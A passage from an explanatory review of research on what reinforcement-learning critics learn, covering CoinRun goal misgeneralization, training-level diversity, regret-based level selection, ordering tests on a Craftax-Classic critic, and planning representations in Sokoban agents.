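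For the network in which either object is enough, the rise in value can be written as 2 × min(1, c + w), where c and w are the coin and wall signals. With both objects in view, c = w = 1. Integrated gradients, the attribution method that Hilton and colleagues used, raises both signals together from zero. The value climbs until each signal reaches one half and then stays flat, so the method gives each object +1. But if the coin is removed, the rise is still 2. A positive attribution for a coin beside a wall therefore does not imply that removing the coin would lower the value.

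### Hilton's objections to the earlier experiments

Before the coin comparison, jbkjr and Langosco had studied the question with the attribution tools from *Understanding RL Vision*. They took the agent that Hilton and colleagues had published and tested it on levels with misplaced coins, where it ignored the coin and ran to the end, as their own agent did. The coin had a positive attribution on ordinary levels but generally had none on the modified levels. They also repeated the search for features using images from the modified levels, and found several features that responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, rather than one clear coin feature. They described these results as somewhat inconclusive.

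Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as heading for the end of the level, but raised three objections to the analysis of the network.

- **The images had changed in more than one way.** The published agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the modified levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the velocity squares. This could matter for the coin in particular, because the coin feature also responds to one of those squares.
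- **The modified levels had determined which features appeared.** The researchers used them both to select the important features and to compute the attributions. A coin feature whose influence had merely weakened might have dropped out of the selection and looked as if it had vanished.
- **A lower attribution has two possible causes.** As noted earlier, it can reflect weaker detection of the coin or less weight for a detected coin. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture of both.

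The comparison on 950 images answers the first objection because Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on the Procgen version themselves. It also avoids the second because it compares the critic's output directly, without selecting any features.

If the critic's output is the same with and without a coin, the network may have failed to detect the coin or may have detected it and given it no weight. In the images from the end of the level, a coin is likely to be near its usual place, where a coin detector should work normally, so the lack of any effect there suggests low weight or the absence of a coin feature. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring the coin feature's activation in both sets of images, then switching the feature on and off while keeping the rest of the image's activations fixed.

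If the detector fails on misplaced coins, a forecaster needs to know where it works, but if the coin has little weight, the forecaster can ignore coins wherever they are.

### How the number of training levels changes the features

Whether the features can be named depends on how varied the training was. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, two agents for each size, and tested them on unseen levels. Two researchers independently rated eight features from each agent. They judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value made sense. For example, a background object should not affect the value. The table shows averages over the two agents, and the ratings are also averaged over the two researchers.

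| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4%–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6%–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10%–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24%–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54%–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75%–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70%–96% |

Both measures rise steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 levels. To explain this, Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data vary enough at that level. When the data vary little, a network can do well by memorising, without features that generalise. Consistent with this, CoinRun shuffles the positions of objects, and the researchers could identify features for objects. The game's colour patterns and rules hardly vary, and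 the layers that seemed to process these were difficult to interpret.

The completion rates are reliable, but the interpretability ratings are much less reliable. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75% interpretable. The raters did not know the number of training levels, but could partly guess it from how smoothly the value rose during play. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which may have exaggerated it. Hilton and colleagues called the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven.

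In an agent trained on only 100 levels, the value rose steadily through the episode, apparently because the network had memorised how many steps remained, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explained why a critic would learn this. They compared two levels of Ninja, another Procgen game, whose opening scenes differ only in their colours and backgrounds. The right action is the same in both scenes, but a PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. With a reward of 10 and γ = 0.999, the true values of the two scenes are about 9.76 and 9.51.

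The visible platforms and bombs don't explain the difference in value between the short level and the long one, because the rest of each level is off screen. A critic can only get both values right by using a feature that identifies the level, such as a black background in the short one and a blue background in the long one. An agent trained on 200 levels gave the shorter level the higher value, and its estimate rose almost linearly through the episode, while the estimate of an agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such linear rise.

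Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on sets of 200 to 10,000 levels. Agents with more training levels scored better on unseen levels, but their critics had larger errors in training. They took this as evidence that an accurate critic can harm a policy when both share a trunk, because the trunk learns level-specific features. The correlation alone does not prove this, since a critic with more levels to memorise would have larger errors even if it had no influence on the policy. Their stronger evidence is that scores on unseen levels improved when they gave the critic its own network and trained the policy's network to predict the advantage instead of the value.

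The separation helped the policy, but the critic's estimates still followed the same line through the episode. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) reports a similar division in Procgen agents. When the actor and critic had separate trunks, the critic's features carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in than a shared trunk's features, and the actor's carried 20% less. A critic may therefore depend on backgrounds and other level-specific details even when the actor does not. This is a problem for forecasting, because such details are hard to list in advance and mean nothing on a new level.

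Training on more levels reduces this kind of memorising, but it cannot separate the coin from the wall. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels, enough for the agent to play well on unseen ones, and the critic still assigned no discernible value to the coin. The platforms, enemies and buzzsaws varied from level to level, but the coin was always beside the wall.

### Training levels that separate the coin from the wall

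Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin at a random position in some fraction of the levels. When just 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins, the agents missed the coin and ran to the end far less often, and higher fractions reduced this behavior further.

The researchers also calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Even the agent trained with no randomly placed coins missed it somewhat less often than this. The coin therefore slightly influenced the agent's behaviour, although the critic's average output showed no sign of this influence.

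Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment with different ranges of coin positions in training. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over only the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

Agents needed more varied training in mazes. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. The agents got better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This may be because an agent loses little by heading to the corner first when the cheese is always near it.

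The toy example helps explain why a small fraction of levels can be enough, and why it sometimes is not. Suppose both features have a strength of 1, and 2% of the training states show only one object. Half of these show a coin, worth 2 points, and half show a wall, worth nothing. The only solution that fits every state then assigns 2 points to the coin and 0 to the wall.

But gradient descent reaches this solution slowly. The network soon learns that the two credits should add up to 2, because 98% of the states provide evidence of it. Only the remaining 2% show how to divide the credit, and errors in the division shrink about 200 times more slowly than errors in the total. If only 0.1% of the states showed an object by itself, the division would be corrected about 4,000 times more slowly than the total. A short training run could end with the total correct and the division still wrong.

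The value of a misplaced coin depends on the policy. As long as the agent runs past such coins, they predict little reward, so training does not push the critic to give them credit. The actor has to start collecting them, perhaps by accident at first, before the critic can learn that they predict reward. The critic probably also shifted credit to the coin in the randomization experiments, but the experiments do not establish this because they measured only what the agents did.

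Training with advantages may help the actor learn from rare cases. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, studied an agent that has to pick up a key at one end of a corridor before opening a door at the other. In training, the agent always starts near the key and already has it whenever it reaches the door, so it can ignore whether it has the key and rely on its position. This shortcut fails if the agent starts beside the door without the key.

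Suau proved that the advantage of a state-action pair contains the factor 1 − P, where P is the pair's share of all the cases that the network represents in the same way. If the agent has the key and moves right in 99% of its visits to the door, the factor for that combination is 0.01, and the factor for a combination that makes up 1% of visits is 0.99. The routine case therefore has less influence on the actor, and rare cases have more. In three simple environments, agents trained with advantages coped with unusual starting points, while agents trained on the expected returns Q(s, a) did not.

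The critic gets no such correction. If it represents only the agent's position, it will still give the spot beside the door a high value when the agent has no key. Advantages can't correct an actor if the rare cases never occur. The CoinRun agents also trained with advantages, but their training levels never separated the coin from the wall, so there were no rare cases to amplify.

### Searching for the rare levels

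Training could seek out rare levels if they carry the useful information. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary training with a method designed to do this. The paper calls a level distinguishing if an agent that perfectly pursues the proxy can fall well short of the best possible return for the real goal. A maze with the cheese away from the usual corner is normally distinguishing.

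Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and 1% of the levels are distinguishing. An agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may end with this agent. The paper's first theorem generalises this by showing that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best average, some acceptable policy purely pursues the proxy. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and whether training finds it depends on the network and the algorithm.

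The alternative is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's expected return on a level and the best possible return there. An agent that ignores the cheese has a large regret on any level with the cheese far from the corner, however rare such levels are. According to the second theorem, a policy within some margin of the ideal on this measure is also within that margin of the best average return on any new mix of the same levels. The guarantee assumes the agent can see the whole level, but a slightly weaker version covers partial views.

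In practice, a second program looks for levels with high regret and gives them to the agent for training. The researchers tested two such methods in three small grid games. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also randomly edits the stored levels.

In two of the games, a maze with cheese usually in the corner and a version of Keys and Chests, agents with ordinary training pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of the mix. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. In the corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The strongest version of ACCEL, which calculated the best possible return exactly, succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

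That exact calculation is rarely available outside small games. The more realistic version estimates the best possible return from the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. In Keys and Chests, where an agent seldom does well on a distinguishing level by chance, this estimate was misleading, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The methods also need a source of distinguishing levels. When the original mix contained none, ACCEL could succeed only if its edits could create them. Finally, the methods rely on the reward being correct on unusual levels.

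These experiments measured the agents' returns, not their critics' estimates, but a critic's errors could affect this kind of training. One way to estimate regret is to subtract the critic's prediction from the best return so far. If the critic gives a high value to the end wall even when the coin is elsewhere, the estimated regret will be too low on the levels that could correct the mistake.

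## Testing a critic with altered game states in Crafter

Langosco and colleagues compared CoinRun images that contained a coin with others that did not, so other differences between the images could have affected the result. Naderi and colleagues avoided this problem in Crafter by changing only one element of a game state and running the critic on both the original and altered states. They argue from the results that a critic trained only to predict reward had learned many of the game's rules.

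### The agent and the ordering test

The agent plays Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) presented in *Craftax*. The rewrite's main advantage is speed. At the highest speeds they measured, 100 billion steps of training would take about three days in Craftax-Classic and about two years in Crafter.

The agent receives 1,345 numbers instead of an image. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes what they represent. For each of the 63 visible squares, 21 numbers encode the terrain and any creature on it. Another 12 count inventory items, and four give the levels of health, food, drink and energy. The rest encode the agent's direction, the light level and whether the agent is asleep.

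This format lets a researcher remove a diamond cleanly by changing a few numbers. Because diamonds have their own input number, it also avoids much of the detection problem in CoinRun, where a background shape could activate the coin feature. But the list doesn't record which achievements the agent has already completed, and the agent has no memory.

Naderi and colleagues trained the agent for 100 billion steps. For most experiments they used a copy saved at 10 billion, when gains from further training had begun to shrink. They froze this copy's weights and had it play 10,000 new episodes. The median episode lasted 632 steps, and the agent collected a diamond in 35.0% of episodes. These episodes supplied the states for the ordering test.

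1. Select states with a certain property, such as the agent facing a diamond.
2. Make altered versions of each state.
3. Use the rules of the game to decide which version should have the highest value.
4. Run the critic on every version and count how often its ranking agrees.

The score depends only on the order of the values, so rating the right version 0.001 points higher counts as much as rating it a whole point higher.

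### A diamond with and without a pickaxe

The researchers took the state just before the agent mined its first diamond in each successful episode. They made versions with and without the diamond, and with and without the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. To remove a diamond, they replaced it with stone. They left out 21 states in which the agent carried enough material to make another iron pickaxe, since losing the first one would then matter less.

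In 95.61% of the remaining 3,483 states, the critic gave its highest value to the version with both the diamond and the pickaxe. A random ranking of the four versions would put that one first 25% of the time.

According to the paper, a critic that only associated diamonds with reward would value a diamond whether or not the agent could mine it. The result is evidence against this, but a critic could pass the test without combining information about the diamond and the pickaxe. The table shows two invented critics whose values change by a fixed amount for each object. Both add 0.5 for a diamond, but one adds 0.1 for a pickaxe and the other subtracts 0.1.

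| Version | Can the agent mine a diamond now? | Pickaxe adds 0.1 | Pickaxe subtracts 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, pickaxe | Yes | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Diamond, no pickaxe | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stone, pickaxe | No | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Stone, no pickaxe | No | 0 | 0 |

The critic that adds 0.1 passes, even though it values a diamond just as much without a pickaxe. A stricter test would compare how much the diamond adds with and without the pickaxe, but the paper does not report this comparison. Shapley values, which *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* applies to critics, would not replace the comparison. They would give the diamond and pickaxe 0.5 each if the two were worth 1 point together and nothing apart, but also if each were worth 0.5 regardless of the other.

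Indirect evidence suggests that the Crafter critic combines them. Extra items usually lower its value estimate, for reasons explained below. If an iron pickaxe also lowers the estimate when no diamond is in view, an additive critic would resemble the last column and fail the test.

Another weakness is that the version that should get the highest value is always the one that really occurred, while the other three are edited. A critic that gave lower values to any slightly odd state would also score well. Starting from states without a diamond and adding one would help to rule this out.

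### Results of all the tests

The chance levels in the table assume that the critic orders the versions at random in each state.

| Expected result | States | Critic agreed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond with iron pickaxe has the highest value of four versions | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron with stone pickaxe has the highest value of four versions | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| Ripe plant has a higher value than unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
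| Late-game inventory lowers the value of both an early and a late scene | 10,000 pairs | 89.1% | 25% |
| Visible water adds most when health and drink are both low | 9,473 | 82.25% | about 23% |
| Visible cows add most when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.24% | about 23% |

The iron test follows the same design as the diamond test, but its lower score is hard to interpret. The researchers had to leave out 3,281 states, a third of the total, because the agent could have made another stone pickaxe. The two tests therefore cover quite different sets of states.

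For plants, the paper also reports the size of the effect. The critic's value estimate was on average 0.652 points higher for a ripe plant than for an unripe one, although eating a plant for the first time earns 1 point. A difference below 1 point is partly expected because an unripe plant may ripen later. The critic also cannot detect whether the agent has already eaten a plant, so its estimate probably averages over cases where eating one earns the point and cases where it no longer does.

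The water test measures how much visible water adds to the value. The researchers took states five steps before the agent's drink level rose, set health to 2 or 9 and drink to 0 or 9, and either kept the visible water or replaced it with grass. For health h and drink level r, the contribution of the water is

Δ(h, r) = V(h, r, water) − V(h, r, no water)

The critic passes if Δ(2, 0) is positive and larger than the other three differences. The food test works the same way, with cows instead of water. Passing these two tests is the best evidence that the critic combines information, because an additive critic would fail them. In the water test, for example, water would add the same amount to its value estimate at every level of health and thirst.

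Most of the failures involved health. With health at 2, water added more value for a thirsty agent than for a fully hydrated one in 98.47% of states. With drink at 0, water added more value at low health than at full health in only 85.63% of states. For food, the figures were 99.82% and 83.53%. Some of these failures may not be mistakes, because an agent near death has little to lose if few rewards remain.

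### Inventory as a sign of remaining reward

The critic's estimate is high at the start of an episode but soon falls and stays near zero for most of it. In one example from the paper, the agent had completed almost every achievement except the diamond by step 300, and the critic's estimate stayed very low until the agent found a diamond at step 610. This makes sense because Crafter rewards each achievement only once. But a critic without memory has to estimate the remaining reward from the current observation alone.

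Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic relied on the inventory. Tools stay in the inventory once made, so an iron pickaxe indicates that the agent has already earned the points for many achievements. When the researchers took a state with an empty inventory and added wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe in turn, the value generally fell.

They then took two observations from each of the 10,000 episodes, one 20% and one 80% of the way through, and swapped their inventories. The late inventory lowered the value of both scenes in 8,906 episodes. In another 100 episodes the two inventories were identical, so the swap could not have any effect.

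In ordinary play, the inventory is a good proxy for the remaining reward. But giving an agent in a late scene an early inventory does not let it earn past rewards again. If play continued from there, the agent would have to remake its tools without earning reward for them, so its actual return would probably fall. The critic's estimate, however, usually rises. As with the end wall in CoinRun, the critic assigns value to something that accompanied reward in training.

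The agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone, yet the critic typically gives a state with stone in view a lower value if the agent has the pickaxe. The researchers attribute this to the inventory shortcut. Someone forecasting the critic's values from the game's rules alone would therefore be right about diamonds but wrong about stone. Knowing about the shortcut helps, but the forecaster also needs to know how strong it is compared with the reward at stake.

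### Why most episodes ended in lava

The agent ended the game by entering lava in 69.0% of the episodes. The share was 78.0% in episodes with a diamond and 64.2% in those without. An agent that dies from hunger, thirst or combat loses up to 0.9 points for lost health, whereas entering lava ends the episode without this deduction.

Naderi and colleagues explain the behaviour with a discounting argument. Once the agent has completed every achievement, it can earn more reward only by regaining health, and it must lose health first. If it loses a point on the next step and regains it 50 steps later, the change in its return is

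−0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ −0.04

The result is negative for any delay, so ending the episode immediately gives a higher return. The argument also applies to an agent that has not yet found a diamond. At this discount factor, a diamond 300 steps away is worth less than 0.05 points, even if the agent is certain to reach it.

During PPO training, the critic's estimates can encourage this behaviour. Entering lava brings no reward and leaves no next state, so its one-step advantage is −V(s). If the critic values the current state at −0.05, entering lava has an advantage of +0.05 and becomes more likely, whereas a positive value makes it less likely.

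The states just before the agent entered lava mostly fit this account. The critic's estimate was negative in 71.84% of them, and food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2%. Health was still full in 57.2%, so in many cases the agent was only about to start losing health. The paper does not report how often these levels were just as low when the agent stayed away from lava, which would be a useful comparison. The agent may also have entered lava by accident in some cases, since the mountains where it looks for ore contain lava.

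The researchers then trained a second agent for 10 billion steps with a penalty of 2 points for any death, including death in lava. With this penalty, entering lava has a positive advantage only if the critic's estimate is below −2. The second agent no longer ended episodes this way, and it collected diamonds and ate plants more often. A penalty would also teach an agent to avoid accidents, so this experiment alone does not prove the discounting argument, but combined with the low food, water and energy levels, it is good evidence. If that argument is right, the critic may be valuing these states correctly, and the agent enters lava because the reward does not penalize ending the episode.

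### Valuing an achievement before ever obtaining it

Copies of the agent saved during training can test whether the critic can value something the agent has never been rewarded for. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent completed each achievement.

| Training steps | Collect iron | Make iron pickaxe | Collect diamond | Eat plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
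| 100 million | 76.5% | 35.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 1 billion | 93.4% | 74.4% | 14.9% | 3.3% |
| 10 billion | 98.3% | 96.6% | 30.5% | 20.3% |
| 100 billion | 100% | 94.4% | 41.7% | 52.8% |

After 100 million steps, the agent often collected iron and sometimes made an iron pickaxe, but it had hardly ever mined a diamond. If the critic had learned a general rule that the right tool makes an ore valuable, it might have applied the rule to diamonds at this stage.

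Naderi and colleagues ran the ordering tests on the saved copies and found that agreement rose as the agent began to succeed. They describe the readings from before the first success as noisy, so there is no good evidence that the critic valued an achievement before the agent first reached it. This is expected from the training method. Diamonds, for example, have their own input number, and no training target contains the reward for mining one until the agent has done so.

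Even a high score early in training would be little evidence of learning. An untrained critic could score close to 100% if it happened to respond positively to both diamonds and pickaxes in almost every state, or close to 0% if it happened to respond negatively to both. The 25% chance level is the average over many untrained critics, and any one of them could score far from it.

The same problem affects the final results, because they all come from one main training run with a single random seed. The 95% confidence interval for the diamond test, 94.92% to 96.27%, reflects how much the score might vary between samples of episodes, but not between agents. High scores on several different tests are unlikely to be luck, but another run could produce a critic with a stronger or weaker inventory shortcut.

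### Whether the critic contains a world model

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has formed an implicit world model. Whether they are right depends largely on how "world model" is defined. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that the term is ambiguous and uses it broadly for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The Crafter critic easily meets this definition.

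*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model more strictly, as an estimate, with limited error, of the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. The paper proves that such a model can be extracted from the policy of any agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state. It does not apply to the Crafter agent, which sees only part of the map and has one fixed reward function.

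Value estimates can also be accurate without showing what happens next. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a reward only at the goal, where the best possible value of a square d steps away is γᵈ. Two squares at the same distance have the same value, so the values show whether a move brings the agent closer to the goal but not which square it leads to. Similarly, the Crafter critic can learn that a diamond and an iron pickaxe together mean a reward is close, without representing how the map and inventory will change when the agent mines the diamond.

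*Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (2025) sets out conditions under which values do identify the next state. If the environment has no randomness, the next state s′ satisfies

V(s′) = (Q(s, a) − r) / γ

If no two states have the same value, this equation determines s′. Crafter meets neither condition, because its creatures move at random and a critic whose estimates stay near zero for most of an episode gives many states almost the same value.

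Other experiments make it more plausible that a critic can contain a world model. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four target positions, then searched for the dynamics that best explained the agents' Q-values. The recovered dynamics were very accurate, even though the Q-values were not. Policies trained only on these dynamics did almost as well as possible on new goals, including reaching a target velocity. The Crafter agent is outside the scope of their study because it observes only part of its environment and has no Q-values.

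In Procgen, Garcin and colleagues found that a separate critic's features carried 324% more information than a shared trunk's about whether two observations were consecutive, but 48% less information about which action the agent took between them. A critic may therefore learn which situations usually follow one another under the agent's policy while representing little about what each action does.

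The Crafter tests support the claim that the critic's estimates depend on objects, tools and health in ways that often match the rules for earning reward. They do not test whether the critic can predict the next state.

### How novel the altered states were

Most of the altered states could occur in ordinary play. An agent may well find a diamond before it has an iron pickaxe, and plants are unripe before they ripen. Replacing water with grass also produces a normal scene. The agent probably saw many closely similar states during its 10 billion training steps, so high scores on the altered states don't necessarily show generalization to unfamiliar combinations.

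Some of the inventory swaps produce states that could never occur in the real game. Building a furnace requires stone, collecting stone requires a wood pickaxe, and the agent never loses its tools, so a late scene with a furnace in view and no pickaxe in the inventory is impossible. The opposite swap, a late inventory in an early scene, is often realistic, since an agent with iron tools may return to grassland for food. The 89.1% result combines possible and impossible states. Reporting them separately would show whether the inventory shortcut holds up in the impossible ones, although even these contain only familiar objects.

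In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) compared a critic's values without editing states by hand. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess network with a policy head and a value head, on puzzles where a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output favoured another. The value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the chosen move in 97.0% of these puzzles, compared with 50% for random guessing.

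Each puzzle has one clearly best line of play, so the expected ranking of the two positions does not depend on a researcher's judgement. However, the selection probably favoured the value head, because the researchers kept only puzzles in which the network also preferred the correct moves after the first. Both positions result from legal moves, which avoids impossible states but also means this method cannot test how a critic values them.

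## Whether the value head predicts what the agent does

A PPO agent chooses actions with its policy head alone, so the value head's output is evidence about behaviour only to the extent that training has made the two heads agree.

Training tends to make the policy head agree with the value head, because the advantage is higher for moves that lead to higher-valued states. But this applies only to moves the agent tries in states it visits, so the two heads need not agree elsewhere.

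The actor has to rank actions while the critic has to predict return, so the two heads can also rely on different features. In the two Ninja levels, for example, only the critic needed the background colour. In a maze, two squares at the same distance from the cheese have the same value but may require opposite moves, so the actor needs information that the critic doesn't.

### The passable wall

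Langosco and colleagues tested whether their CoinRun agent's actor and critic agreed by letting the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. They reasoned that if the actor pursued what the critic valued, the agent would stay at the wall or return to it after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked on through it every time. In the typical episode they plot, the critic's value estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin usually is in training.

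The researchers concluded that the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. On this reading, the critic learned a proxy for the coin, and the actor learned a proxy for the critic's target. The researchers attribute the difference to inductive biases, which lead a network to favor one solution over another when both fit the training data. They add that the actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value function.

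The result is strong evidence that the agent does not stop where the critic's output is highest. It walked on in all 114 cases, so the true rate of walking on is very likely above 97%. The result is weaker evidence about what the actor pursues, because training episodes ended as soon as the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so it had no chance to learn to stop or turn back there. An actor that had no target and had only learned to move right and jump over obstacles would also have walked through the wall.

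The critic predicts future reward. In training, a high value near the wall meant that the agent was about to collect the coin, usually by continuing to the right, so a high value there does not imply that the agent should stay. The critic had no training data from beyond the wall, so its lower output there may only reflect the absence of the usual signs that a level is ending.

In one further test, the agent could start to the right of a passable wall, with open ground on both sides. If it went left, the wall would be a plausible target. In another, the agent could face an obstacle that it can pass only by first going left. If its target were the far right, it should take the detour, whereas an agent with a simple habit of moving right would keep pushing against the obstacle.

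Whichever explanation is right, anyone who used the critic to predict that the agent would stop at the wall would have been wrong every time.

### Measuring agreement in mazes

The wall test covers one unusual situation. Alexander Turner (TurnTrout) proposed a broader measurement in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), a post asking readers to forecast findings about one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. The agent had trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5-by-5 region. Under Turner's measurement, the two heads agree if the actor's most probable action leads to the neighbouring square with the highest value.

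Readers had to estimate how likely agreement was to reach 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% and 99.5% in each of three settings:

- at decision squares in test mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere;
- at all valid positions in those test mazes;
- in training mazes, at positions within the top-right region.

A decision square is the square where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner diverge. In the post, the team promised to give its own answers in a later retrospective.

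An invented decision square shows what the measure can and cannot detect.

| Value of next square towards cheese | Value of next square towards corner | Actor's probability of going towards cheese | Actor's probability of going towards corner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.80 | 9.60 | 80% | 20% | Agree on cheese |
| 9.60 | 9.80 | 20% | 80% | Agree on corner |
| 9.80 | 9.60 | 20% | 80% | Disagree |
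| 9.71 | 9.70 | 49% | 51% | Disagree |

The heads agree in the second row, but the agent still misses the cheese, so a high agreement rate would not show that either head had learned the right target. The last two rows count equally as disagreements, although the last is almost a tie in both heads.

Neighbouring squares in these mazes are likely to have nearly equal values because γ is 0.999. If the agent is 20 steps from the cheese, a step towards it leads to a square worth 9.81 and a step away leads to one worth 9.79, assuming the agent takes the shortest path from there. An error of little more than 0.01 in each estimate could reverse their order. Some disagreement between the value head and the agent's actions is therefore likely even in training mazes, so the rate of disagreement there is a useful baseline for the test mazes.

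The average over all positions could also overstate how well the value head predicts the agent's actions, so decision squares are the stricter test. In a corridor with two exits, unrelated heads would still agree about half the time. And until the agent reaches the decision square, the cheese and the corner lie in the same direction, so an actor heading for one would agree with a critic that assigns high value to the other.

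Even there, a disagreement does not always mean that the critic is wrong. If the agent would go to the corner and stay there even after a first step toward the cheese, its true return is zero whichever way it steps first. An accurate critic would then give both squares a value near zero, and tiny errors would determine which one ranked higher.

In the chess puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues used, the value head nearly always rated the correct move above the one the network chose. So when the value and policy heads disagree, the value head can be better at identifying good moves but less accurate at predicting what the network will play.

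### Agents that act on their value estimates

Some agents do use value estimates to choose actions. A Q-learning agent learns an estimate of Q(s, a), the expected return after each possible action, and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. If such an agent stood at the passable wall and estimated 9 for staying, 8.5 for going left and 6 for going right, it would stay, even if all three estimates were badly wrong. Its value estimates predict its behaviour by design, apart from any random actions it takes to explore. Predicting its next move requires the estimate for each action, though, because the value of the current state alone does not show which action has the highest estimate.

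Other agents look several moves ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) lists four things an agent needs to do this: a representation of states, a transition model that gives the result of each action, a rule for deciding which states to explore, and a value function for choosing between plans. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, uses its policy head to pick promising positions to explore, scores them with its value head, and passes the scores back to the moves that led there.

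For this kind of agent, the value of the present position gives little information about the next move. Predicting the move requires knowing which later positions the search reaches and what values they receive. A deeper search may correct a bad estimate by finding out what happens next, but it may also increase the error, since a search for high values tends to find positions that the value head overestimates.

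### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Two studies found that agents without a built-in search can learn to plan in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

Both studies used a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent network that carries activations from one move to the next. Its three layers run three times before every move, and each square of the board has its own set of activations. The network has a policy head and a value head, and it was trained without being given a model of the game or a search procedure.

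In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are simple models that predict a quantity from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network itself must represent these future moves. The predictions improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, as if it was using the time to refine its plan.

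The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the vector for the direction leading into the long route at its start. The routes were for the agent in 200 levels and for a box in another 200. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route with these vectors and with random vectors of similar size.

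| Layer edited | Agent took long route | With random vectors | Box took long route | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely across the five sets of random vectors, but the trained vectors clearly did better on average. These edits redirect the agent by changing its plan, not through the value head, which takes the network's activations as input but does not affect them.

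Bush and colleagues also found plans in levels unlike those in training, including levels with extra boxes and targets, walls that appeared or disappeared during play, or no agent on the board. They give individual examples but no success rates.

Taufeeque and colleagues studied another DRC agent and found its plan in individual channels, without using a probe. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent plans to push a box right from that square. They identified 59 of the 96 hidden-layer channels as path channels. When they erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 random path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

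Editing the channels for box movements made the agent switch to an action the researchers had chosen in 86.3% of cases. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements worked less often, in 53.2% of cases, partly because those channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box.

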